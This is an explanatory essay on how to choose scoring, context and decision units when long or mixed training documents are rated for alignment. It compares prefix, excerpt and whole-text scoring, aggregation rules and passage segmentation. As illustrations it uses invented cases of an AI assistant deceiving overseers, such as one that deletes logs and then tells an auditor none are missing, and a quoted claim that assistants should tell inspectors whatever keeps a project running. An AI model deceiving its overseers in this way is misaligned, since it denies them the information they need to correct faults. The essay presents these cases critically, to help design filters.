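# Choosing the unit of analysis when long or mixed documents are scored for alignment

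## What is being scored when a document gets an alignment score?

Alignment scoring uses a language model to rate texts against criteria about how AI systems behave, for example whether a text endorses honesty or shows an AI system accepting correction from the people who run it. The texts are often training documents, such as web pages, PDFs, forum threads and books, from which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or word fragment). Developers have reason to want these ratings because a model learns from whatever its training text contains, and there are billions of documents, too many for human readers to rate.

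It is obvious what an alignment score refers to when a text is short and has one theme, but often less clear when the text is long. An article may argue for candour over several pages and then, near the end, praise a machine that fools its inspectors. This is a mixed document, meaning that its parts would receive sharply different scores if a judge saw them separately. Whoever scores it must decide whether to score the whole text, its opening, or each passage in turn. A passage is any contiguous part that gets its own score, from a sentence to a fixed-length window. Scoring by passage also requires an aggregation rule, the formula that combines the passage scores into one score for the document. Little published work tests these choices on alignment criteria. Most studies measure related properties instead, such as educational value, writing quality or toxicity, and their findings may not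 carry over.

### Judges, rubrics and distilled classifiers

An LLM judge is a large language model instructed to score a text against written criteria. A program gives the model a prompt containing the criteria, the permitted scores and the text. The model outputs a score, sometimes with a reason, and the program stores the score with the document.

The criteria and the scale together make up the rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria that evaluators can check independently and reproducibly. The definition is meant for assessing models' answers, but it fits training documents well enough. Rubrics differ in how finely they divide the judgement. A holistic rubric gives a single overall score, such as a rating from 0 to 10 for how well the text supports honest conduct by AI systems.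 An analytic rubric gives separate scores for, say, honesty and acceptance of oversight. An atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the text presents deceiving a supervisor as admirable.

Whether a rubric asks a yes-or-no question or a graded one matters more as texts get longer. If it asks whether a text praises deception anywhere, one sentence in a book is enough for a "yes", so long documents will get more yeses than short ones. A scorer answering a graded question is more likely to judge the text as a whole, and the same sentence may then count for almost nothing. The wording of a rubric can therefore determine how the parts of a mixed document combine into a score, even if the rubric's writer never considered this.

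Rubrics used in practice are long. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) labels documents on 18 properties, including content quality, reasoning depth, commercial bias and safety, but not alignment. Its rubric is about 8,000 words long and lists, for each property, the permitted values, positive and negative examples, and rules for telling adjacent values apart. The large judge models received the rubric in a prompt of about 14,000 tokens, several times the length of many web pages.

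Running a large judge with a prompt that long over billions of documents would be very expensive, so the judge usually labels only a sample. A distilled classifier, which is a small, cheap model, is then trained to reproduce those labels reasonably well and scores the full collection. Idahl and colleagues trace the current form of this method to FineWeb-Edu. For that dataset, a large model scored sample documents for educational value, a small classifier learned to predict the scores, and only documents whose predicted scores met a threshold were kept. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) reports that this left 1.3 trillion of the original 15 trillion tokens.

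The *propella-1* models do the same job as a distilled classifier, but they are small language models that write out their labels. Fine-tuning taught them the rubric, so their prompt needs only about 800 tokens. On one H100, a data-centre graphics processor, the largest of them labels a million documents in roughly 10.3 hours. Idahl and colleagues compared its labels on 3,000 test documents with those of Gemini-3-Pro, a much larger model, and found agreement of 0.779 on a composite scale where 1 is perfect. That figure measures agreement with another model, which may itself be wrong. It is also an average over documents, so a small model could reach it while labelling mixed documents badly.

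A classifier distilled from a judge's scores learns to score the same unit the judge did. If the judge scored whole pages, the classifier's score for a single paragraph is an extrapolation. A team that changes the unit after labelling may have to pay for the labelling again.

Idahl and colleagues object to single scores because one number combines several qualities that a user might want to separate. Their 18 labels separate these qualities, but each label still applies to the whole document. A document can be assigned several content types, which shows that it is mixed but not where each part begins and ends.

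### What the scores are for

Scores are most often used to remove documents below some threshold from the training set. A score can also set a document's weight, so that the model sees highly rated text more often or learns more from it. Scores can also be used to select text for rewriting. Idahl and colleagues cite BeyondWeb, a project that reported 7.7 times faster training after systematically rephrasing documents, though this result concerns general training efficiency rather than alignment. Finally, scores can be used just to measure how common a kind of content is, without changing the data. Idahl and colleagues used their labels this way to compare the make-up of well-known training datasets.

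These uses have different requirements. To rewrite a twenty-page document, an editor needs to know where the problem is, and a low score for the whole document doesn't show that. A weight on a document applies to everything inside it, unless the training software can weight passages separately. For measurement, the result depends on the denominator. If every page in a collection has ten passages, and one page in ten contains a single passage that praises deception, then such praise appears in 10 per cent of the pages and 1 per cent of the passages. A reader who sees only one of these figures could badly misjudge the collection.

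### Scoring unit, context unit and decision unit

Social scientists faced this problem long before language models existed, in content analysis, the systematic sorting of texts or broadcasts into categories. Klaus Krippendorff's textbook *Content Analysis* distinguishes sampling units, recording units and context units. *Analyzing Media Messages* (Riffe, Lacy and Fico, 2005), which draws partly on Krippendorff, explains the terms for media research. The sampling unit is the item the researcher selects from all the material, such as a newspaper story or an episode of a programme. The recording unit is the element the coder categorises. The context unit is the material the coder should examine to categorise that element properly, and it must be at least as large as the recording unit. In a study of soap operas by Olson, which Riffe and colleagues describe, each sexual behaviour was a recording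 unit and the scene around it was the context unit.

They add an analysis unit, the unit used in the statistics. A researcher may record single acts of violence and then analyse the average number per programme. The analysis unit can't be more detailed than the recording unit, because a computer can combine records but can't break them into smaller ones. Likewise, passage scores can be combined into a page score later but can't be recovered from one. This favours scoring small units, at least in trials, although the judge then has more tokens to read. With an 800-token prompt, it reads 4,800 tokens to score a 4,000-token page whole and 12,000 to score it as ten separate passages, unless the software reuses its work on the repeated prompt.

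For scoring documents, three terms will do:

- The scoring unit is the stretch of text that receives a score. It corresponds to the recording unit.
- The context unit is the stretch that the judge may read in order to score the scoring unit.
- The decision unit is the stretch that someone keeps, removes, weights or rewrites because of the score. Content analysis has no exact counterpart, since its practitioners report on texts and leave them as they found them.

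All three units can differ in a single case. Suppose a judge has to score the sentence "The assistant told the auditor that no logs were missing." Alone, it reads like a report of honest cooperation. But the judge learns from the surrounding paragraph that the assistant had deleted the logs an hour earlier, and that the writer calls the answer clever, so the judge gives the sentence a 1. The team discards any page that contains a sentence scored below 3, so it discards the whole page. Here the scoring unit was a sentence, the context unit a paragraph and the decision unit a page.

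Cruder versions of this have been in use for years. Penedo and colleagues describe the filters used for C4, an older web dataset. One filter discards a whole page if it contains any word from a list of bad words, regardless of context. Another drops individual lines that lack closing punctuation, so its decision unit is the line. When Penedo and colleagues tried the punctuation rule by itself, it removed around 30 per cent of all tokens. Both rules test surface features, which take far less context to judge than honesty does.

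How much context a judgement needs is partly an empirical question. *Cortex* (2026), which describes software for content analysis, advises researchers to test their units on small samples, because results can vary significantly with the size of the context unit. Attitudes and values generally emerge more strongly in larger contexts, which matters for alignment criteria because they are largely about attitudes. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) warns that too large a unit, full of extraneous material, can mislead both human and machine annotators. A judge can partly follow both pieces of advice by reading a page but scoring only one paragraph of it. The second work also mentions condensing a long document into a targeted summary before annotation. The judge then scores the summary, and whatever the summary leaves out has no effect on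 the result.

### Why a document is an accident of collection

Most pipelines score whole documents because the data arrives that way. A document is one record in a collection, and its contents depend on how someone gathered the texts. Much training data comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots. A crawler stores what it finds at one web address on one visit, which may be a single essay, an article with two hundred comments, or an entire book. A long discussion that a forum spreads over six addresses becomes six documents.

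Later processing changes a document's boundaries again. Common Crawl supplies both the raw page code and a ready-made text version. Penedo and colleagues found that the text version kept too many menus and too much boilerplate, so they extracted the text from the raw code instead, and models trained on their extraction did better on general benchmarks. Two teams can therefore get different documents for the same address from the same crawl. Removing duplicates has a similar effect. Penedo and colleagues report that some datasets remove repeated lines, others repeated paragraphs, and others near-identical documents. In the first two cases, a document may have lost parts before any judge reads it.

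Krippendorff (2014), in *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua*, criticizes units chosen for convenience, such as book pages, 30-second intervals of conversation and the first 100 words of articles. These are easy to separate and count, and they seem objective, but they can produce meaningless data. For example, 30-second slices of a talk show may separate questions from their answers. Much the same criticism applies to a crawler's record. *Machine-assisted quantitizing designs* (2023) suggests thinking of units as the rows of a table. Few would dispute giving each painting a row in a table of artworks, but a whole book can seldom be reduced to one data point, and a researcher interested in content will more likely want a row for each paragraph or sentence. The later statistical analysis can still account for which rows belong together.

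Smaller units do not guarantee clear judgements, however. According to *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* (2016), human coders usually struggle to place sentences, paragraphs or entire documents in a single category, and their agreement suffers. Krippendorff is also wary of units that readers mark out as they go, unless someone has tested whether different readers mark out the same ones. Both problems are worse in comment threads and anthologies, where one record contains text by many writers.

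Dividing the text is only one of three operations Krippendorff describes. The others are identifying which segments are relevant to the research question and categorising or valuing those segments. The relevance step would be easy to skip when scoring for alignment. A travel blog may contain one paragraph about a chatbot and thirty about Portugal, and a rubric on AI honesty doesn't apply to the thirty. If the judge must still score them and gives them a 5 or a 10, the page's score will mostly reflect how much the author wrote about Portugal. A "not applicable" label avoids this.

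### Two pages

Two hypothetical pages illustrate the choices. Each has ten 400-token passages, and a judge has scored each passage for alignment from 0 to 10, where 10 means the text fully meets the rubric's criteria.

| Passage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page A | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Page B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

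The example is tidier than real data because every passage is relevant to the rubric and all have the same length. Krippendorff distrusts standard units like these, and a boundary every 400 tokens may well fall in the middle of an argument.

Page A matches or beats Page B in nine of ten passages, but its seventh passage is far worse than anything on Page B. The mean, minimum and maximum of the passage scores may therefore rank the pages differently. A judge that reads all of Page A and returns a single score also weighs the seventh passage against the other nine, but by a rule that nobody has specified. The decision unit matters too. If a team can only keep or remove whole pages, it must either give up 3,600 tokens with scores of 7 and 8 or train on 400 tokens with a score of 1. Being able to remove single passages avoids this tradeoff.

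## Should the judge read the whole document or only part of it?

Scoring only the prefix, or opening part, of a long document takes less compute than scoring the whole document. A pipeline can do this without anyone having chosen it, because every language model has a context length, the largest number of tokens it can take in at once, and software commonly cuts longer texts at that point. The pipeline then records the result as the document's score, although it describes only the beginning.

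### Scoring the opening

The classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, the 2024 web dataset selected for educational value, read only part of each long document. In *Documents in fineweb dataset may exceed max context length of this classifier*, a thread on the classifier's discussion page, divonysus asked what happened to over-long documents during curation. Hugging Face, which released the dataset, replied that its code truncates them to the model's context length. NVIDIA's *stages.text.classifiers.fineweb_edu*, which documents a version of the classifier for large clusters, gives the maximum as 512 tokens. At about four characters per token, that is about 2,000 characters, or roughly one page of a paperback.

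The cut is easy to overlook. NVIDIA also documents an optional character limit, and notes that the software doesn't truncate the text if this limit is unset. But the limit applies only to text before it enters the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The 512-token maximum presumably still applies afterwards.

In another thread, *Limitation*, a user said the classifier reads only the first 1,500 characters, somewhat fewer than the estimate above. The user complained that such a short input wastes the ability of Llama, the large judge whose scores the classifier learned to reproduce, and that the classifier can miss lengthy educational content. The same objection applies to the higher estimate. The user asked for a similar small model with a longer context.

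FineWeb-Edu was useful even though long documents were scored only on their opening. Filtering raised a test model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 33 to 37 per cent. Prefix scoring probably suits educational value fairly well, because the first page of a textbook chapter is a good guide to the tenth. It is riskier for alignment criteria. A writer may describe an AI system's deception neutrally for several pages and only then call it admirable, in which case the prefix score is too high. An article that opens by quoting a manifesto in favour of deceptive machines and spends its remaining pages refuting it gets a score that is too low.

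Page A from the previous section shows the first error. A 512-token prefix contains all of its first passage and 112 tokens of the second, and both passages score 8. The passage that scores 1 begins at token 2,401, outside the prefix, so it doesn't affect the score. Page A therefore gets about 8, and Page B gets 7.

### Scoring both ends

Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) describes a dataset of more than 3 trillion tokens from PDFs, which tend to be much longer than web pages. The post's date of 6 January 2025 must be wrong, because the post mentions evaluations from May 2025 and cites a December 2025 report on the OLMo 3 models. January 2026 is more likely.

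The end of a PDF can be hard to obtain. Common Crawl used to cut off every file at 1 megabyte, which left 25.6 per cent of PDFs incomplete in one 2023 crawl, compared with about 2 per cent of ordinary web pages. Hugging Face tried to download the incomplete files again and recovered 162 million of 303 million.

The Hugging Face team wrote four prompts to score the texts: two for educational value, one for instructional or question-and-answer content, and one for how cleanly the software had extracted the text. None concerned alignment. For each prompt, a large Qwen3 model labelled about 300,000 samples, and the team trained a small classifier, ModernBERT-large, on the labels. The team scored the first 2,048 tokens of each document. If a document was longer than 10,000 characters, the team also scored the last 2,048 tokens and kept the higher score.

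In a document of 20,000 tokens, the first excerpt covers 2,048 tokens, or about 10 per cent, and both excerpts together cover about 20 per cent. The remaining 15,904 tokens in the middle do not affect the score. Shorter documents can also be only partly covered. A document of 9,900 characters has about 2,475 tokens but is too short for a second excerpt, so the judge does not read its last 400 or so tokens. A slightly longer document gets two overlapping excerpts that cover all of it.

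Keeping the higher score is reasonable if the aim is to find good documents. The last pages of a report often contain references or an index, which would otherwise lower a useful report's score. Hugging Face used the educational scores for this purpose, keeping the top 10 per cent of documents in each language.

The same rule is less suited to finding bad documents. Hugging Face also wanted to remove bait PDFs, which look like free books but consist of keywords and perhaps a few real pages, so it removed English PDFs that scored below 1 on the question-and-answer prompt. Because the rule uses the higher of the two scores, the filter catches a long file only if both ends look like spam. A long bait file with real pages at the front and keywords at the end stays in.

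An alignment filter with this rule would make corresponding mistakes:

- It overrates a book with a harmless introduction and a last chapter in praise of deception, because the introduction supplies the score.
- It also overrates a text whose two ends are fine and whose middle is bad, since nobody scores the middle.
- It underrates a sound discussion of AI oversight if a provocative quotation opens it and another closes it.

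Reading the whole document does not ensure that a bad passage lowers its score, because the rule keeps only the higher of the two excerpt scores. Page A has 4,000 tokens, so the two excerpts cover it completely. Suppose each excerpt's score is the average of its passages' scores. The first half of Page A then scores 7.8, and the second half, which contains the bad passage, scores 6.4. The rule keeps 7.8. Both halves of Page B score 7, so Page A again ranks higher, even though the classifier has now read the bad passage. Keeping the lower score would reverse the order. A later section compares such formulas.

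### Adding a sample from the middle

*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), from Essential AI, describes a dataset of 23.6 billion web documents. A distilled classifier with half a billion parameters labelled them for topic, page type, complexity and quality. Neither the classifier nor its judge read long documents in full. If a text had more than 30,000 characters, a program took 10,000 from the beginning, 10,000 from a random place in the middle and 10,000 from the end. It joined the excerpts under the headings "beginning", "middle" and "end", and the model labelled them in a single call.

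Essential AI shortened documents to save time. It puts the maximum input at about 7,500 tokens, but it cut by characters because running a tokenizer over every document first would have taken extra processor time. It cut the small model's training data the same way, so that the model learned from the kind of input it would later receive.

In a 20,000-token document, 7,500 tokens is 37.5 per cent of the text, whether the tokens are sampled or taken as a plain prefix. The advantage of sampling is that the ending is always included and most places in the middle have some chance of being included. A 7,500-token prefix never contains a 400-token passage in the exact centre of the document, while the random excerpt contains all of it in about 17 per cent of draws. The chance is much lower near the edges of the middle section, and a passage that starts directly after the opening excerpt has almost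 no chance, because only a window at the very edge would include it.

A 17 per cent chance is too low for deciding whether to keep a single document, and two runs may give the same document different scores. Random excerpts are more useful for estimating how common some kind of content is in a collection. A prefix misses everything that writers tend to put late in a text, and scoring more documents doesn't correct this. Many of the misses from random excerpts average out over a large collection, although the program above would still undercount passages near the edges of the middle.

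Sampling works best for properties that most of a document shares. Hugging Face also used it at an earlier stage of its pipeline, to predict whether a PDF needed optical character recognition (OCR), which turns images of pages into text. It trained a classifier on features from eight random pages and some facts about the whole file. A scanned book is usually scanned throughout, so eight pages are informative. But if praise for deception occupies one page out of three hundred, a sample of eight will probably miss it.

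The excerpts also lack context. If the random window starts halfway through a quotation, the judge can't tell whether the author agrees with it. The headings at least mark the gaps, so the judge has less reason to treat a jump between excerpts as a flaw in the argument.

### One call on the full text

A judge that receives the whole text can consider how the author frames it. This matters for alignment criteria because the same paragraph may be a recommendation, a warning or a joke, depending on the framing. A satirical column might recommend machines that lie and reveal its real view only in the last sentence. A character in a novel may defend deception in chapter two and regret it in chapter twenty. Idahl and colleagues include a related distinction in the safety part of their rubric, where annotators must separate discussing a harmful topic for educational purposes from promoting it. A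 judge can make that distinction only if its context unit includes the part that reveals the purpose.

Idahl and colleagues' *propella-1* models score a document in one call and can take about 64,000 tokens, enough for a 20,000-token report. However, their usage instructions recommend truncating documents at 50,000 characters, or about 12,500 tokens, so longer documents are scored on a prefix, though a long one. A truncated document may end with a marker that shows where the text stopped. Under the rubric, annotators should not lower the completeness rating because of it, but the other ratings are still based on the text before the marker.

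The table shows the share of a document that each scheme covers, at four characters per token.

| Scheme | Most text scored | 4,000-token document | 20,000-token document | 100,000-token document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | first 512 tokens | 13% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| FinePDFs, first excerpt only | first 2,048 tokens | 51% | 10% | 2% |
| FinePDFs, both excerpts | 4,096 tokens | 100% | 20% | 4% |
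| Essential-Web | about 7,500 tokens | 100% | 38% | 8% |
| *propella-1*, as recommended | about 12,500 tokens | 100% | 63% | 13% |

The differences between the schemes hardly matter for most web pages. The average input to Essential AI's small model, over about a million documents, was 934 tokens. The differences matter more for books, because a 100,000-token book adds as many tokens to the training set as a hundred such pages, and every scheme in the table skips at least 87 per cent of the text in books.

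The main reason to score only part of a document is to save computing time. Idahl and colleagues report that their largest model reads 50,100 tokens per second on one H100 graphics processor and writes 3,900. Its output is short, so most of the time goes to reading. At that speed, a million documents of 20,000 tokens, each with an 800-token prompt, would take about 115 hours on one processor. Scoring only the first 2,048 tokens of each would take about 16. The real gap is probably wider, because the speed was measured on much shorter documents and the work per token increases with the length of the text. For a sample of a few thousand documents, either approach would take less than an hour.

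A second risk is that the judge reads a short passage but gives it no weight. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) studies this problem for toxic content, offensive language and hate speech. The researchers placed harmful sentences among harmless ones and gave the mixture to widely used language models. They varied the length of the input, the share of it that was harmful (from 0.05 to 0.50), the position of the harmful content (beginning, middle or end), and whether that content was explicit or implicit.

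Each of these factors could affect an alignment judge, but the harmful shares in the experiment are high for this purpose. The bad passage on Page A makes up 0.10 of the page, which is within the range tested. The same 400 tokens would make up 0.02 of a 20,000-token report, and a single 25-token sentence would make up about 0.006 of Page A. The type of content also differs. Hate speech often contains words that identify it, whereas a writer can praise deception in polite language, which is closer to the study's implicit cases. A team can only learn how often its own judge misses such passages by measuring it.

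A judge that often misses bad passages may still do better with the full text than a more attentive judge with excerpts. Suppose a 20,000-token document contains one bad passage of 400 tokens, equally likely to be anywhere. The two FinePDFs excerpts contain all of it about 17 per cent of the time. A judge that reads everything therefore needs to notice only about one such passage in six to match a judge that reads the two excerpts and never misses anything. This comparison leaves out cost and false alarms. False alarms may well become more common as the judge reads more text, and a team with a fixed budget might prefer to score only the openings of seven times as many documents.

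### The aggregation rule in the rubric

Even when the judge reads the whole document in one call, the wording of the rubric can act as an aggregation rule, as the previous section noted. The FinePDFs prompts show how much such rules can differ within one project. In the prompt for extraction quality, Hugging Face tells the judge to give 0 if there is any garbled text, even if 90 per cent of the extract is perfectly readable, so the worst part alone decides the score. The original educational prompt works by adding points, and one decent part is enough to earn the first, because the extract needs only some basic information on educational topics and can also contain advertisements and other irrelevant material.

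The educational prompt allows less irrelevant material at higher scores. The third point allows "some extraneous information", the fourth allows only a minimum of irrelevant material, and the fifth requires an extract without any non-educational content. An excellent lesson with an advertisement in the middle can easily score 3 but should not score 5. Whether a mixed document passes the filter therefore depends on the threshold. In its comparison of filters, Hugging Face set the educational score threshold at 1.5, in the lenient part of the scale. A threshold of 4.5 would have removed almost every mixed document.

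The *propella-1* rubric applies different rules to different properties within a single call. Annotators estimate what percentage of a document is real content rather than menus and similar page elements; 90 to 100 per cent earns the top rating, and 70 to 89 per cent the next. For personal information, one private individual's name is enough to flag the document. For reasoning, Idahl and colleagues suggest counting words such as "because" and "therefore" per thousand tokens, which adjusts for length, but a single proof can put a text in the highest category.

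| Rubric | Condition | Implied rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, extraction quality, score 0 | any garbled text | the worst part decides |
| Hugging Face, educational value, first point | some basic educational information | one good part is enough |
| Hugging Face, educational value, fifth point | no non-educational content | every part must qualify |
| Hugging Face, question-and-answer content, score 1 | mainly lists, forms or similar material | the larger part decides |
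| Idahl and colleagues, content ratio, top rating | at least 90% real content | the share decides |
| Idahl and colleagues, personal information | one private person's details | one instance is enough |

Nine of the ten passages on Page A are good. A rule like the one for content ratio would put the page in the top band, while a rule like the one for extraction quality would give it 0. Both scores follow correctly from their rubrics.

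A rule in the rubric can also conflict with how the pipeline picks a document's score. If Hugging Face also applied its default to the extraction prompt, a long PDF with a clean beginning and a garbled end gets 3 for the first excerpt and 0 for the last, and the pipeline keeps the 3. The prompt's strict rule then applies within each excerpt but not to the document as a whole.

It is hard to tell from the FinePDFs results whether strict or tolerant wording works better. Hugging Face trained models on the filtered data and found that the educational filter did best, while the extraction filter made almost no difference although it removed 64.2 per cent of the data. But the two prompts differ both in the property they measure and in how they combine the parts of a document, and either difference could explain the gap. A fair test would keep the property fixed and change only the rule for combining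 parts.

Many rubrics leave the rule open. The question-and-answer prompt tells the judge to choose the score that "best represents the extract's quality level", which is clear enough for a uniform text. For a mixed one, the judge has to decide what "best represents" means, and it may decide differently from one document to the next. An alignment rubric can avoid this by stating the rule. For example:

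> Consider only the parts of the text that concern the conduct of AI systems, and ignore the rest, however long it is. If there are no such parts, answer "not applicable". Otherwise, start with the score from 0 to 10 that fits most of the relevant text by length. If any passage presents an AI system's deception of the people who oversee it as admirable, and the author does not reject that view anywhere in the text, the score may not be higher than 3, even if the passage is a single sentence. Quote the sentence that led to this limit.

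Suppose the seventh passage of Page A praises deception in this way. Most of the page deserves an 8, but the limit lowers its score to 3, well below Page B's 7. A team that cares more about the general tone of a text could replace the limit with a deduction of at most one point for a short lapse. Both pages would then get a 7. Which rule is better depends on how the team will use the score, but with either one, someone has made a choice that other people can see.

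The judge may still fail to follow the wording. Asking for the quotation makes one kind of failure easy to detect, because a program can check whether the sentence occurs in the document and a person can check whether it says what the judge claims. But if the judge overlooks the passage, it has nothing to quote, and the page's score stays at 8.

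## If passages are scored separately, how long should they be and how much context do they need?

The main argument for scoring passages separately is that a judge is less likely to overlook a bad paragraph if that paragraph is all it has to score. But someone then has to decide where each passage ends, and a badly placed cut can separate a claim from the sentence that rejects it. Splitting a document into short passages also requires many judge calls (separate requests to the model), and each call normally repeats the rubric.

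### Four ways to divide a document

Sentences are the smallest unit a program can easily find. At 25 tokens each, a 20,000-token document has about 800. Sentence scores show an editor exactly where a problem is, but many sentences mean little without the sentences around them. For example, "That would be a mistake" could be advice for or against deception, depending on what came before.

Paragraphs are the writer's own divisions and usually keep a claim together with the reasons for it. A 20,000-token document has 200 paragraphs if they average 100 tokens each. Paragraphs work less well as units for long quotations, which writers often set as separate paragraphs, and for fiction, where each new speaker starts a new paragraph. Software that extracts text from a PDF may also lose the paragraph breaks.

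Fixed windows don't depend on punctuation or layout, but their boundaries can fall anywhere. Windows of 400 tokens divide the document into 50 passages. If a quotation and the author's rejection of it together take up 100 tokens, and their position is random, a boundary cuts through them about 25 per cent of the time.

The usual answer to this is to overlap the windows. If each window starts 200 tokens after the previous one, any stretch of up to 200 tokens is complete in at least one window, and the number of calls rises from 50 to 99. But overlap also doubles the number of boundaries, so the chance that some window contains only part of the 100-token stretch rises to about 50 per cent. Overlap therefore makes the problem worse for a team that acts on the lowest score from any window. It helps if the team takes the score for each stretch of text from the window where that stretch is nearest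 the middle.

Splitting a document into its own sections, such as chapters or the parts under each heading, keeps whole arguments together. Scoring ten sections of 2,000 tokens takes only ten calls. However, a section of that length can still be mixed, and many web pages have no headings.

The table assumes that every call repeats an 800-token prompt.

| Unit | Calls for 20,000 tokens | Tokens read | What it often cuts apart |
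|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence, 25 tokens | 800 | 660,000 | a statement and the reply to it |
| Paragraph, 100 tokens | 200 | 180,000 | a displayed quotation and the comment on it |
| Window, 400 tokens | 50 | 60,000 | anything that crosses a boundary |
| Window, 400 tokens, half overlapping | 99 | 118,800 | the same, but one window has it whole |
| Section, 2,000 tokens | 10 | 28,000 | an early claim and a much later retraction |

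If each sentence is scored separately, 640,000 of the 660,000 tokens are copies of the prompt. A reasonable compromise is to join neighbouring paragraphs until they reach about 300 tokens, and to split much longer paragraphs between sentences. That gives about 67 passages, few of which begin or end mid-thought.

### What political scientists learned from cutting by hand

Political scientists have argued about the same choice for human coders. The Comparative Manifestos Project, which has measured political parties' policy positions for decades, divides each manifesto into quasi-sentences, each of which is all or part of a sentence that states one distinct policy proposition. This was meant to capture every proposition whether the writer preferred long sentences or short ones. Benoit, Daubler and colleagues (2011), in *Coding Instructions and Dataset Description from Manifesto Text Unitization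 Study*, describe the project's scanned manifestos, on which a trained coder had marked the units by hand and written one of 56 codes in the margin beside each.

In *Natural Sentences as Valid Units for Coded Political Texts*, Däubler, Benoit and colleagues (2012) questioned whether cutting texts into quasi-sentences by hand was worth the effort. Coders were very unreliable at identifying quasi-sentences, while a program can find ordinary sentences the same way every time. In an Australian manifesto, for example, the coder treated a sentence about production sustainability and "its matching twin, environmental sustainability" as one unit about environmental protection. Another coder could plausibly have cut it at the "and" and coded the first half as support for productivity.

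Däubler and colleagues made ordinary sentences easy to identify by ending them at a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or semicolon, and by counting each bullet point as a sentence. They then compared codings of the same texts by sentence and by quasi-sentence, using material that contained 8,481 quasi-sentences. They held that the reliable unit should replace the unreliable one if the change did not appreciably alter the measured political content of a text, and they favoured sentences.

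Sentences and quasi-sentences may also differ less than their definitions suggest. One excerpt used to test coders had 83 sentences, and an earlier project had counted 112 quasi-sentences in it. A quasi-sentence never extends beyond one sentence, so at most 29 of the 83 sentences can have been split. At least 54 sentences (65 per cent) were therefore the same unit under either method.

Däubler and colleagues assume, however, that only totals matter, such as the share of a manifesto devoted to the environment. As with the random excerpts in the previous section, errors can average out when a team measures a whole collection, but not when it deletes individual passages. If a good passage gets a low score and a bad one gets a high score, the average may be correct, but the team still deletes the good passage and trains on the bad one.

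*Strategies for political-statement segmentation* (2025) describes the manifesto project's practice of cutting units by hand as still prevalent, and notes that models relying on these boundaries are of limited use for automatic coding because existing language tools don't supply them. A distilled classifier would have the same problem, because a team can't use a unit on billions of documents unless a program can find it, even if the unit fits the rubric well.

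### How much context helps with a single sentence

Value detection is closer to alignment scoring than policy coding is. It identifies which human values a text expresses, such as security, tradition or caring for others, and writers often express these without naming them. Much of the work uses data from ValueEval, a series of shared tasks in which research teams test their systems on the same texts. For *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (2023), Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues collected 9,324 arguments, and three crowdworkers labelled each for 54 values. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) reports that the 2024 task moved from arguments to single sentences from news articles and manifestos, with 19 values. The 2024 labels also distinguish values that a sentence presents as attained from those it presents as constrained.

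In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) used the 2024 data to test how much surrounding text a model needs. The models always scored one sentence, which they saw alone, with up to two sentences on either side, or with the full document. Yeste and Rosso compared two sizes of DeBERTa, a small model they trained on about 45,000 labelled sentences, with three large language models given only instructions and definitions. DeBERTa corresponds roughly to a distilled classifier and the large models to LLM judges.

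The results are macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 scores for all 19 values. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the true labels that the model finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Sentence alone | Two sentences either side | Full document |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, base | 0.260 | 0.280 | 0.285 |
| DeBERTa, large | 0.242 | 0.207 | 0.280 |
| Gemma, 12 billion parameters | 0.198 | 0.194 | 0.181 |
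| Qwen, 72 billion | 0.215 | 0.193 | 0.171 |
| Mistral, 123 billion | 0.208 | 0.216 | 0.202 |

The full document helped both trained models but none of the prompted ones. Yeste and Rosso conclude that context is useful when a model can learn to use it, and that for an untrained model it also brings in unrelated content. More text did not always help even the trained models, since the short window made the large DeBERTa worse.

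The documents were also short, averaging 28 sentences, and DeBERTa received at most 824 tokens. The experiment therefore gives little guidance on how a judge would handle the rest of a 20,000-token report. The prompted models date from 2024 and 2025 and had no worked examples, so current judges may use context better. All the scores are low. About half of the sentences express no value, and some values are very rare.

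Adding the document changed many labels for a small net gain. For the base version of DeBERTa, it changed the set of labels on 52.8 per cent of sentences. Of the changed sets, 25 per cent became exactly right and 18 per cent stopped being right, which is about 13 and 10 of every 100 sentences. Most of the remaining changes replaced one wrong set with another.

The prompted models gained more from better definitions than from more of the document. Yeste and Rosso wrote 58 short notes that define the values, give labelling guidance and explain how similar values differ. A program added the two notes that best matched each sentence. This improved every prompted model in every context condition, by 0.022 to 0.025 on average. Two randomly chosen notes gave Gemma only a slight gain when it was given the sentence alone, and no measurable gain when it was also given the window or the document. This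 suggests an alignment judge might benefit from being given the parts of the rubric relevant to the passage, such as its examples of quoted deception, before being given more of the document.

A later result shows how much the setup matters. In *Beyond Independent Labels*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) trained the base version of DeBERTa on sentences alone, tuned a separate cut-off for each value, and reached 0.293. The earlier experiment used one cut-off for all values and reached 0.260. The difference of 0.033 is larger than the 0.025 the base model gained from the full document, although the two experiments also differed in other ways. A prompted Qwen model with 72 billion parameters reached 0.243 in the later study.

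Systems can also work in steps. According to *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026), the best English system in the 2024 task used a cascade, in which earlier decisions limit later ones, to reduce false labels. In alignment scoring, a small model could first discard passages unrelated to AI conduct. But Yeste and Rosso, reviewing their own earlier work, mention that such a filter can also block relevant sentences, which no later step recovers.

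### Quotation is not endorsement

The most serious error with isolated passages occurs when a text quotes a cruel or deceptive statement in order to reject it. Consider this invented paragraph:

> The vendor's chief engineer told the inquiry that "a clever assistant tells inspectors whatever keeps the project running". The inquiry disagreed. Inspectors can correct only the faults they hear about, and an assistant that hides faults stops them from deciding what to correct. The city was right to cancel the contract.

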